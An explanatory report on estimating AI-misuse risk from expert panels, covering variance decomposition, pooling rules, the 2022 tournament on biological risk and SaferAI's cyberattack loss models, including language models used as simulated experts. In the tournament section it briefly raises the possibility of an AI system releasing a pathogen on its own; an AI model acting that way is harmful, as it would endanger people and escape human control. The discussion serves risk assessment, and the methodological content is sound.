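A panel's combined estimate can be wide because each expert is unsure of their answer, because the experts disagree, or because a different risk model would give different answers.

Each reason calls for a different response. If nobody knows how often ransomware victims pay, every expert's range will be wide, and the researchers should collect payment data. If two experts are confident in figures that differ by a factor of 100, they should explain their reasoning to each other, because one may have evidence that the other lacks, or may be counting different losses. If the risk model leaves out the losses of the victims' suppliers, the researchers need a different model, because more data and discussion would only lead the experts to agree more closely, and with more confidence, on a figure that is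 too low.

More data can't remove all of an expert's uncertainty, because some of it is about luck. Whether a piece of malware reaches a large shipping company may determine the year's losses. Murray and colleagues leave this kind of chance out by asking experts how unsure they are of each factor's average value, "within the bounds of the model". The resulting range therefore understates how much losses could vary from year to year, and it excludes any doubt about the model itself.

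### The same range from three different panels

Suppose three panels of four experts each estimate the annual loss from an invented misuse scenario. Each expert's beliefs follow a bell curve on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a standard deviation of 0.6 means the expert puts about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of four of their median.

| Panel | Experts' medians | Standard deviation of each expert |
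|---|---|---|
| Unsure | All $1 billion | 0.93 |
| Divided | $100 million, $1 billion, $1 billion, $10 billion | 0.6 |
| Agreed, but asked in two ways | All $174 million through a risk model, all $5.8 billion when asked directly | 0.6 |

If an analyst gives equal weight to every expert and to both ways of asking, the 90% range for each panel is about $30 million to $34 billion. The panels' expected losses are also similar, between $7.7 billion and $9.9 billion. A minister who sees only these figures can't tell whether to pay for better data, arrange a discussion among the experts or have the model revised. A discussion would probably achieve little for the unsure panel, since its members already agree with each other.

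### Splitting the variance

Analysts can measure the separate parts if they keep each expert's answers. They use the law of total variance, which *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) gives in this form:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] + Var(E[*Y*|*X*])

*Y* is the loss in powers of ten, and *X* is the expert whose answer the analyst uses. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and E is an average. The first term is the average of the experts' own variances, and the second is the variance of their central estimates. Machine-learning researchers often call the first term "aleatoric" (due to chance) and the second "epistemic" (due to ignorance). Those labels mislead for a panel, because most of an expert's own range may also reflect ignorance.

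The divided panel's medians are 8, 9, 9 and 10 in powers of ten, and a bell curve's median equals its mean.

- Within experts: each has a variance of 0.6² = 0.36, so the average is 0.36.
- Between experts: the medians lie −1, 0, 0 and 1 from their average of 9, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.50.
- Total: 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.86.

Disagreement between experts makes up 58% of the variance (0.50/0.86), slightly more than the 51% that Murphy and colleagues found in the first LEAP surveys.

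*Courtroom Analogy* (2026), a paper on machine classification, writes the disagreement term in another way that is useful for planning a discussion. If *w* is the weight of an expert and *μ* their central estimate, disagreement equals

½ Σₖ Σⱼ *wₖ wⱼ* (*μₖ* − *μⱼ*)².

The sum runs over pairs of experts, so it shows which pairs are furthest apart. In the divided panel, half of the total comes from the pair at $100 million and $10 billion, so a facilitator with only an hour should spend it on those two. If each of them moved halfway towards $1 billion, disagreement would fall from 0.50 to 0.125 and the pooled range would narrow to between $71 million and $14 billion. The formula gives the same result whether they moved because of evidence or to be polite.

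The 58% also depends on measuring harm in powers of ten. In dollars, disagreement accounts for only about 10% of the divided panel's variance, because the most worried expert's own estimate has such a long upper tail that it outweighs nearly everything else, including the gaps between experts. Powers of ten are better for judging whether experts agree on the rough size of a harm, while dollars are closer to what is needed for setting a budget. A published share therefore means little unless the researchers say which scale they used.

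Doubt about the model adds a third term to the variance. Suppose the researchers put the question to the divided panel in a second way, and every median rises by 0.5, which is roughly a tripling. The panel's average is 9 by one method and 9.5 by the other. If both methods get equal weight, each average lies 0.25 from the midpoint, which adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the variance. The new total is 0.9225, of which 39% comes from the experts' own uncertainty, 54% from disagreement between them and 7% from the difference between methods.

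Switching methods would raise the expected loss from $7.9 billion to about $25 billion, even though the choice of method accounts for only seven per cent of the variance. A change of method can move all the experts' estimates in the same direction, whereas disagreement spreads them out on both sides of the average. Analysts should therefore report the size of the shift along with the method's share of the variance.

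The model term can be zero even when the method matters a great deal. Suppose the second way of asking raises the expert at 8 and one of those at 9 by 0.5, and lowers the other two by 0.5. The panel's average stays at 9, so the calculated model uncertainty is zero, although every expert's answer has changed threefold. The analyst will notice this only by comparing each expert's answers under the two methods.

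These parts are hard to recover from a pooled curve. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets* (2026) describes a machine-learning system trained on ranges from several experts, and splits the system's uncertainty into the same three parts. The part meant to represent disagreement reliably matched the real variation between experts only when the training explicitly required it to. A fitted curve can evidently have the right width even when the parts that make it up are wrong, which is a good reason to publish the individual answers.

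### What pooling rules do to disagreement

Most decisions need a single figure, so the analyst has to choose a rule for pooling the experts' estimates. The choice matters most when experts disagree by factors of ten, as they often do about rare catastrophes. The table applies four common rules to two cases. In the first, three experts put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. In the second, the analyst wants the divided panel's probability that losses exceed $10 billion.

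| Rule | Experts who answer 0.1%, 1% and 10% | Divided panel: chance of losing over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 3.7% | 15% |
| Average of quantiles, in powers of ten | Does not apply | 4.8% |
| Median of probabilities | 1% | 4.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.03% | 3.1% |

Averaging probabilities keeps all of the disagreement, and the pooled variance equals the total in the calculation above. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the probability a decision-maker should use. Averaging also makes the expected loss of the pooled curve equal to the average of the experts' expected losses. But for rare events the highest answer nearly determines the result. If the expert at 10% had said 50%, the average would have jumped from 3.7% to 17% with the other two answers unchanged. The pooled range is also too wide if every expert is well calibrated,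 because it adds their disagreement to ranges that were already wide enough. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, however, so the extra width may partly correct for their overconfidence.

Quantile averaging removes the disagreement between experts. The analyst separately averages their 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles. On a logarithmic scale, this gives the divided panel a range of about $103 million to $9.7 billion, exactly as wide, in powers of ten, as one expert's range. Medians of $1 million, $1 billion, $1 billion and $1 trillion would have produced the same result. The method is reasonable if the differences are noise, for instance because the experts share a view and translate it clumsily into numbers, but it is a poor choice if they hold rival theories of what attackers will do. The result also depends on the scale, since averaging the same percentiles in dollars gives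 a range of $312 million to $29 billion.

The median is popular because a single careless or extreme answer can't move it far, which is why Murray and colleagues use it for the summary that experts see before their discussion. But this also limits the influence of an expert who has good reason for an extreme answer. If three experts answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1%. It would still be 1% if the third expert had said 90%, even if she were the only one who had read the relevant intelligence.

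The geometric mean of odds is less familiar. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The analyst multiplies the three experts' odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. An answer ten times lower then offsets one ten times higher, which suits rare events. If new evidence leads every expert to double their odds, the pooled odds also double, which is generally not true of an average of probabilities. However, a single very low answer can sharply reduce the result. If the expert at 0.1% had said one in a million, the pooled figure would have fallen tenfold, to 0.1%, while the plain average would hardly have changed. If any expert answers zero, the pooled probability is zero.

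There is decent evidence that pooling estimates generally improves accuracy. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites studies in which a group's average or median was consistently more accurate than individual estimates, because individual errors tend to cancel out. It also mentions a newer finding that a small number of skilled traders largely drive the accuracy of prediction markets, which would favour giving more weight to skilled experts over weighting all experts equally. Pooling does not correct mistakes that the experts share, because only errors that differ between people cancel out.

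In a risk model, experts can disagree about every factor and still agree about the total. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, and another expects 100 attempts with a 10% success rate. Both expect 10 successful attacks. An analyst who averages each factor first gets 550 attempts and a 5.5% success rate, or about 30 successes, three times what either expert expects. Murray and colleagues avoid this by picking one expert at random in each run of their simulation and using that person's answers for every factor. Over many runs, this amounts to averaging the experts' probabilities for the total.

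No pooling rule is best for every panel. If the choice of rule would change a decision, the disagreement between experts is large enough to investigate before anyone acts on the pooled figure. In that case, the analyst should report each expert's answer alongside the pooled figure.

### Using direct estimates to test a risk model

Experts' answers show how much they disagree, but usually not how much they doubt the model, since they all fill in the same one. One way to detect that doubt is to also ask them to estimate the total directly. Halstead and Righetti, who used both methods in their survey on computer worms, argue that direct estimates take account of doubts about how the risk model is built. An expert who thinks the model ignores something important can allow for it when estimating the total. If the direct estimates differ systematically from the totals calculated with the model,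 the experts may be rejecting the model.

Such a gap could indicate that the model used by Murray and colleagues omits some attack routes. When an attacker has several routes to the same goal, the model calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. Two independent routes with success rates of 10% and 20% give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. A fuller version would add a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but the researchers set this term to zero for simplicity. If unlisted routes had a 5% chance of working, the total would be about 32%. An expert estimating the total directly could allow for such routes without being able to name them.

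Breaking a risk into parts also makes it easier to see where experts disagree, for instance over how many people would attempt an attack. Halstead and Righetti point to evidence that it improves accuracy in some cases, but they warn against breaking a risk down too far. When data is sparse, simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones. Extra factors are also more likely to be correlated, and they give researchers more choices that outsiders can't easily check.

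Murray and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Smaller questions are easier to answer, but they require the modeller to specify particular routes, and some real ones will be missing. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms behind the same small step, so that their combined answers describe no coherent attack. The route each expert has in mind matters less for a broader question such as "will this group get into the network?" The researchers therefore stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than leaving it whole.

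Comparing direct and calculated estimates can reveal problems with the model, but the gap between them is not a precise measure of model uncertainty, because some of it comes from how people respond to different questions. A list of ways an attack could succeed may bring to mind possibilities that a question about the total would not. An expert asked for a total may start from the last large attack in the news.

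Small errors in estimates of the parts also compound. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a true success rate of 85%, and an expert estimates 90% for each. The calculated chance of success is then about 35%, when it should be about 20%. The model's structure is sound, and the entire gap comes from the five-point error at each step. Experts can also give a total that is inconsistent with their own estimates of the parts because nobody has asked them to compare the two.

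Researchers can remove some of these effects. They could randomly assign half of a large panel to each method, so that nobody's first set of answers influences the second. Afterwards they could show each expert the total implied by their answers about the parts and ask whether they accept it. An expert who rejects the total may decide that they overestimated one of the parts, such as the success rate, in which case they have found an inconsistency in their own answers. If they still stand by every part, they have found a fault in the model and can often say what it is.

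The more serious objection is that both methods can be wrong even when they agree, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The same experts, with the same background reading, will bring many of the same mistakes to both questions. If none of them has thought of a new kind of attack, it will be missing from both the model and their direct estimates. A small gap between the two results is therefore only weak evidence for the model, though a large one is a reason to distrust it.

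### Narrow questions or one broad one

SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues developed their method, builds its models from experts' answers to very narrow questions. In its cyber work, an expert might estimate the chance that one type of attacker completes one step against one type of target, given an AI system that can solve security exercises up to a certain difficulty. A critic and a member of the SaferAI team debated online whether this produces better estimates than describing the AI system to experts and asking them to estimate the annual damage.

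The critic expected the broad question to do better, because multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage misses how these quantities affect one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses mount, companies will improve their defences and governments may intervene, while the easiest targets will already have been hit. An expert can take all this into account when estimating total damage, even if they can't write down a formula. The critic still wanted experts to explain their forecasts and to use explicit models as aids, so that others could check their reasoning.

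The SaferAI researcher replied that experts in the organisation's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that the answers to them were easier to combine. The researcher added that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so a broad one might leave each picturing a different scenario. A textbook on elicitation cites three studies in favour of breaking questions down, but these date from the 1980s and 1990s and may not apply to AI misuse. The researcher also conceded that the benefit of narrower questions might be lost when the answers are multiplied. SaferAI's models treat their factors as independent, and modelling the links between them would require more expert estimates.

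The critic and the researcher disagreed most sharply about whether easy agreement among experts was a good reason to prefer narrow questions. The critic thought it was not. If experts agree on every narrow fact but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the facts combine, and the organisers' choice of model hides that disagreement. The researcher replied that the experts may not disagree about the world at all, because each may have had a different scenario in mind when estimating the total. Narrow questions help to separate such misunderstandings from real disputes. However, the researcher admitted that varied interpretations might be useful, since averaging over them would cover more assumptions, and that the team had not tested this.

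The critic's argument about consensus is stronger. Agreement on the parts implies agreement on the total only if the experts also accept the formula, which the narrow questions don't cover. But this doesn't make the broad question more accurate, because an expert can forget about defenders' reactions as easily as a modeller can. The strongest reason for the narrow approach, which the SaferAI researcher also gave, is that a model that attributes risk to particular factors helps people choose mitigations. A single figure for total damage doesn't help people decide whether to spend money on detecting intruders or on keeping them out.

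Both sides could support asking experts both broad and narrow questions to see where the answers differ. The SaferAI team wanted to do this and use the broad estimates to correct the narrow ones, but it didn't have enough of the cybersecurity experts' time or the money to pay for more.

### The 2022 tournament on biological risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was an attempt to reduce disagreement through argument. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast catastrophic risks, shared their reasons in teams and tried to persuade one another. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports both groups' final medians.

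| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological-risk specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% of people die within five years, natural or otherwise unengineered pathogen | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Over 1% of people die within five years, engineered pathogen | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
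| Human extinction by 2100, natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Human extinction by 2100, engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The specialists did not give higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every risk, but their median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times higher. If the two groups count equally, the average of their probabilities is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. The average also drops to about 0.1% if the analyst weights the groups by size, since 73 superforecasters and only seven specialists completed the final survey. These calculations are rough because they start from group medians, but the fivefold difference in the pooled risk comes entirely from how the analyst combines the estimates.

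The groups did not move closer together on that question. Compared with a survey before the tournament, the superforecasters' median had fallen about tenfold, while the specialists' had risen slightly. Dropout can't explain this, because the pattern also holds among those who completed both surveys.

The tournament is weaker evidence than it seems that discussion cannot settle such disputes, because the two groups never properly argued about the question on which they differed most. The organisers kept the questions on extinction and on deaths of at least 10% of humanity out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments could spread dangerous information. Participants answered these questions in separate surveys, without giving reasons. On the questions about deaths of more than 1% of humanity, which they did discuss, the two groups' final medians differed by a factor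 of only two to three.

The reasons forecasters did exchange suggest that part of their disagreement was about models. To estimate the chance of a natural pandemic killing over 1% of people, teams looked at how often this had happened before. Most arrived at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which several noted would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. But forecasters disagreed about which centuries to count and how much modern medicine had reduced the relevance of the older record. For biological weapons, they disagreed about whether to count failed and suspected attacks or only successful ones, how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus, and why anyone would use a weapon that is so hard to target. Each forecaster made these modelling choices privately, and a variance calculation would count all the resulting variation as expert disagreement. Whether variation is classed as disagreement or model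 uncertainty therefore depends partly on whether the researchers supply a common model.

The tournament also illustrates the problem with comparing direct estimates and pathways. The specialists gave higher overall risks from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, yet they expected fewer laboratory escapes that kill over 1,000 people by 2050 (a median of 0.5, against 0.68). They expected more biological attacks with over 1,000 deaths (3.4 against 2), but fewer with over 100,000. Their median for those deadlier attacks was zero for both states and other groups, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 for states and 0.038 for other groups.

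Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their views on particular pathways, or that the specialists were thinking of pathways the tournament did not ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. The first would be an inconsistency and the second a gap in the model, and the published medians don't show which explanation is correct. The mismatch may also arise because a group's median answers to different questions can come from different people, so the medians may not fit together even if each person's answers are consistent.

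It is unclear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions and may be no better than others at judging risks decades away. The specialists were few and included eight graduate students, and the organisers recruited some of the tournament's experts through organisations concerned with existential risk. The specialists were probably more worried than a typical biosecurity expert, so some of the gap may reflect who took part.

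Superforecasters do not always give lower risk estimates than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, they thought a major AI-driven harm by 2050 was somewhat more likely than the experts did. However, that question was not specifically about biology, and its threshold for harm was far lower than any in the table.

Some of the remaining disagreement may have been about policy. The tournament asked for the overall probability of each outcome, so forecasters had to guess which protective measures governments would adopt. Two people with identical views about pathogens could give very different answers if one expected strict screening of synthetic DNA orders and the other did not. Williams proposes asking instead for the risk under specified policies, which would remove this hidden source of disagreement and produce the estimates needed to compare mitigations.

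## Cyber misuse: damage estimated from the steps of an attack

SaferAI's models of cyberattacks also use conditional questions, but the condition is an AI system's ability rather than a government's policy. SaferAI published nine of these models in December 2025. Each calculates the expected annual loss caused by attackers who get no real help from AI, then by attackers whose AI system can solve hacking exercises up to a stated difficulty.

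### Six steps from scenario to annual loss

Murray and colleagues intend the method for several kinds of AI risk, including biological weapons, but have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. It has six steps.

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, and keep the combinations that seem to matter most.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
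3. Set a baseline by estimating every factor for attackers without useful AI.
4. Pick an indicator of AI ability for each factor, such as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each factor's distribution and multiplies the values together.

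To get the chance of success in the second step, SaferAI multiplies the chances of passing each stage of the attack. Experts estimate each chance on the assumption that the attacker has passed the stage before. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the researchers considered mapping every route through one typical network instead, but decided against it because data at that level is sparse and a single network would represent the others badly.

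### An invented example

Suppose gangs break into medium-sized firms, spread through their networks and lock their files. Without AI, the three stages have success rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, so 6% of attempts succeed. An AI system raises the first two rates to 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed. It also changes the other factors a little.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
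|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Chance of success | 6% | 10% | 1.67 | 46% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 17% |
| Annual damage | $120 million | $360 million | 3 | 100% |

The annual damage triples although no factor doubles, and the marginal risk is $240 million. The last column divides the increase among the factors using SaferAI's method, which relies on Shapley values, a rule for sharing credit among joint causes. When the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio, so the chance of success accounts for ln(1.67)/ln(3), or 46%, of the increase. A defender reading the table would look first at the stages of the break-in.

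These are only best guesses. For the Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst fits a distribution to the expert's range for each factor. One draw might produce 90 gangs, 31 attempts, a 12% success rate and $0.9 million per success, for a total of about $301 million. The next might produce 150 gangs, 22 attempts, 7% and $2.5 million, or about $578 million. After 10,000 draws the computer sorts the totals. The 500th-lowest is roughly the 5th percentile, the 9,500th is roughly the 95th, and the average of all 10,000 is the expected harm.

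Multiplying the four low ends together, and then the four high ends, would be simpler but would give far too wide a range. Suppose each factor is lognormally distributed, with a 90% range from half the best guess to double it. The low ends multiply to $22.5 million and the high ends to $5.76 billion. Because four independent factors are seldom all low or all high in the same draw, the simulated 90% range is only $90 million to $1.44 billion. The simulated damage averages about $510 million.

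### The pilot of March 2025

Murray and colleagues first tried to turn benchmark results into risk estimates for a single stage of one attack. In that stage, a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company must create and install malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI.

The experts looked at five of the 40 hacking tasks in the benchmark Cybench. The fastest human team on each task took between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI system could solve. They put the chance at 30–35% with the AI systems of the time and at 40–65% with a system that could solve all of Cybench.

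Seven of the twenty people invited completed the exercise. The researchers excluded answers from two who had misread the question, so the figures for the harder tasks come from five people, split between two discussion groups. Much of the final range's width comes from a disagreement between these groups. The first argued that many gangs have limited skills, so an AI system that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The second replied that the tasks are well defined and separate, while real malware development involves many interconnected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well.

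In the published answers for a task that took the fastest human team about four hours, the three members of the first group gave 55%, 40% and 60% before discussion, and 60%, 55% and 60% afterwards. The two members of the second group moved from 35% and 32% to 33% each. Each group became more uniform, but the gap between their averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. With five people this may be chance, but it suggests that a panel's final spread can depend on how its members are grouped. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks were in order of difficulty.

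The pilot covered neither the number of attackers nor the damage, so it gives no estimate of harm.

### Nine scenarios and two benchmarks

For the full study, SaferAI sorted attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the top units of the most capable states, and worked with four security experts to choose nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Attack | Target | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
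| Lone amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Small and medium-sized firms | Largest relative increase |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Clinics, law firms, schools | Increase |
| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of passwords | Small and medium-sized firms | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Flooding online services with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware | Small firms | Increase |
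| Crime syndicate | Ransomware | Large firms | Decrease |
| State-level group | Sabotage | Regional electricity company | Increase |
| State-level group | Sabotage | Multi-state electricity company | Increase |
| Top state unit | Espionage | Weapons manufacturer | Decrease |

The count of seven increases out of nine is less informative than it looks, because SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to noticeably help attackers. Most of them were therefore likely to show an increase.

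The researchers examined more than 20 security benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Both benchmarks have fixed scoring, and the AI systems of the time were far from solving either completely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of Cybench, and the best system on BountyBench completed 12.5%. These scores define the "state of the art" in the study, which dates from October 2025 and so does not describe current systems. The researchers also modelled a "saturated" level, at which an AI system can solve the hardest tasks they had selected. Expected losses were generally much higher at that level.

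Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, so the estimate for invoice fraud by email relies on experts' guesses about how well a model that is good at hacking exercises can write convincing messages. This scenario has the largest relative increase at the state of the art.

Different factors explain the increases in different models. AI raises the number of attackers in one model, the chance of success in another and the damage in a third. Attempts per attacker are not the largest contributor in any of the nine. The number of ransomware gangs attacking small firms rises but the number attacking large firms barely changes, so the models give no clear sign that AI lets gangs move up to bigger victims.

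### The human panel

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. SaferAI approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. The model has ten factors, and for each one the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, making 50 sets of answers per person. Each set followed the four-part IDEA question. The experts gave both rounds of answers in their own time, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. To save effort, the researchers skipped stages that already had a success rate of at least 85% without AI.

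The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage). Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The difference in agreement is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having noticed the baseline.

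SaferAI also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew that informed colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range had a mean of 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were evidently as confident as experts near the average.

In the human panel's combined estimates, the average annual loss was above the 75th percentile, so a small share of very bad outcomes accounts for much of the expected harm.

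### Language models as simulated experts

For eight more scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of the specialists, who would each have had to give hundreds more answers. The researchers wrote five descriptions of security experts with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each one. The model received the baseline, broke the benchmark task into parts, gave a first estimate with a range, considered what that range implied and gave a final estimate. A second round after sharing the answers made little difference, so the researchers dropped it. One human specialist checked all the results for implausible values.

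The human panel and the simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The total is the product of three quantities, so these gaps compound. If the simulated experts were 54% lower on each quantity, their total would be about a tenth of the panel's. The panel did expect much larger increases in total loss than the simulated experts, in places more than ten times larger.

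The comparison does not show which panel was right. SaferAI notes that the simulated answers resembled those of its more cautious human experts. But the simulated answers were sometimes logically inconsistent, because the model gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though it was told that such a system could also solve all the easier ones. The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, possibly because they were all the same model given different descriptions.

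*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea further with panels of five simulated experts based on other language models. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's nine models, so the test is not fully independent. The panels predicted AI systems' scores on three security benchmarks, given the scores of other systems. Panels based on the two leading models missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. The panels' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

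This is good evidence that language models can estimate a missing figure in a table of similar ones, but there are no neighbouring figures to go by when estimating how many more gangs will take up ransomware. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system outperformed every system the panel had seen, and SaferAI's estimates for the saturated level require the same kind of extrapolation.

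When Lorenz and Fritz reran both SaferAI studies, their simulated panels matched the human ones on most quantities and differed most on open-ended counts. They traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to a question that was unclear about what the expert should take as given. Once they reworded it, the panels gave consistent answers. Some of the apparent difference between human and simulated experts may therefore come from the wording of the questions. Testing a questionnaire on a language model before sending it to people would be an easy way to find such faults.

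### What the gap does to a ranking

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but suggests that they can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first. That would be reasonable if the simulated experts' estimates were too low by the same factor in every scenario, because the order would stay the same. In the ransomware comparison, however, the simulated experts agreed with people about probabilities but gave lower estimates of quantities, so they may underrate the scenarios in which AI mainly adds attackers, attempts or damage.

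A small disagreement of this kind can reverse the ranking of two scenarios. Suppose each scenario costs $1 billion a year without AI. Simulated experts estimate that AI would raise the first to $3 billion, entirely through the three quantities, and the second to $4 billion, entirely through a better chance of success. If human experts' estimate of each quantity in the first scenario were 1.5 times as high, its total would be $10.1 billion, well above the second scenario's $4 billion.

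The two decreases at the bottom of the ranking deserve even less trust. The simulated experts partly attributed them to the AI of the time misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. But the experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the central estimates stay the same. For example, a lognormal loss with a median of $100 million and a 90% range of $10 million to $1 billion has an average of about $266 million. Narrowing the range to between $50 million and $200 million cuts the average to $109 million, so AI would appear to reduce the expected loss by 59% even though only the experts' stated certainty had changed.

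SaferAI could fix much of this with moderate effort. If simulated experts are also reliable on probabilities in the other scenarios, human experts need to estimate only the quantities. That would take 48 sets of answers (three quantities at two levels of AI ability for eight scenarios), about as many as each member of the ransomware panel gave.

Ranking mitigations also requires increases in damage measured in dollars, but SaferAI presents its main comparison as ratios to the baseline. Converting these ratios to dollars means multiplying by the baseline, so any error in the baseline carries over to the dollar figures used in the ranking.

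### Setting a baseline from poor data

SaferAI built each baseline from police and government reports, security companies' figures and past cases, and had one specialist review it. Good data was scarce. Criminals do not report their failures, many victims keep quiet, and sources give widely different values for the same quantity.

Estimates of the total global cost of cybercrime provide a check on such figures. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), reviews 27 of them. Seven came directly from their sources, and the researchers calculated the other 20 from data on particular countries or crimes. Published totals range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, and each estimation method has a weakness.

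| Source of the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Complaints to the authorities | Most victims never complain |
| Surveys of firms or individuals | Nobody verifies the losses |
| Payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets | Misses money paid in other ways |
| Scammers' reported takings | Covers only scams |
| Economic models built on known incidents | Incidents that become known are unusually severe |
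| Companies' figures without a published method | Outsiders cannot check them |

One estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses depends heavily on the share of losses assumed to be reported to the FBI. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. If that was only 10% of US losses, and losses are proportional to the size of an economy, the world total is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $630 billion, where 3.8 is the ratio of the world economy to the US economy. If 90% of losses were reported, the total is about $70 billion. The 10% figure goes back to a remark by the head of the FBI's complaint centre about the share of victims who report, not the share of losses. People who lose more are probably more likely to report, and if so, multiplying by ten overestimates the losses.

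Lukosiute and colleagues preferred surveys, which also reach victims who never went to the police. They extrapolated worldwide from a British government survey of businesses and an American academic survey of individuals, then added spending on security. They estimated a total cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, and $100 billion in security spending.

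Some AI companies use $100 billion in damage as a threshold for stronger safeguards. On the central estimate of cybercrime damage, AI would cross that threshold by increasing cybercrime by 20%, which could happen through more efficient versions of existing attacks. The required increase is 100% on the low estimate and 10% on the high one. The report acknowledges that this uncertainty makes it impossible to detect a 20% rise caused by AI in the totals afterward. It recommends watching for more direct signs, such as AI-generated code in malware or discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

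The $500 billion figure suits SaferAI's fraud and ransomware scenarios better than its espionage and sabotage scenarios. It covers fraud and ransom payments but leaves out stolen designs and interrupted business, which are most of the harm in espionage and sabotage. It also counts security spending as damage, so if firms respond to AI by buying $20 billion of protection that prevents $20 billion of losses, the total does not change. The figure is still useful as an upper limit on the fraud and ransomware models. For example, a model that put ransomware losses among small firms at $800 billion a year would almost certainly contain a mistake.

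### Adaptation and linked errors

SaferAI's models do not yet account for how criminals and victims react. SaferAI conceded that this is "probably the biggest drawback" for now, in the online debate about narrow and broad questions under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, its introduction to the models.

The effect can be large in either direction. In the invented example, AI raises the annual damage to $360 million. If high profits double the number of gangs, the damage rises to $720 million. If firms instead improve their security and cut the success rate of each of the three stages by a fifth, it falls to about $184 million, which is only about 50% more than without AI. The critic in that debate also listed slower effects that the models leave out. For example, companies may use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and early losses may lead to better security for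 years. SaferAI left out defenders' responses because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be true for the first months after a new AI system appears, but it is a weaker basis for estimates of annual harm. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect of AI on cybercrime could even be beneficial.

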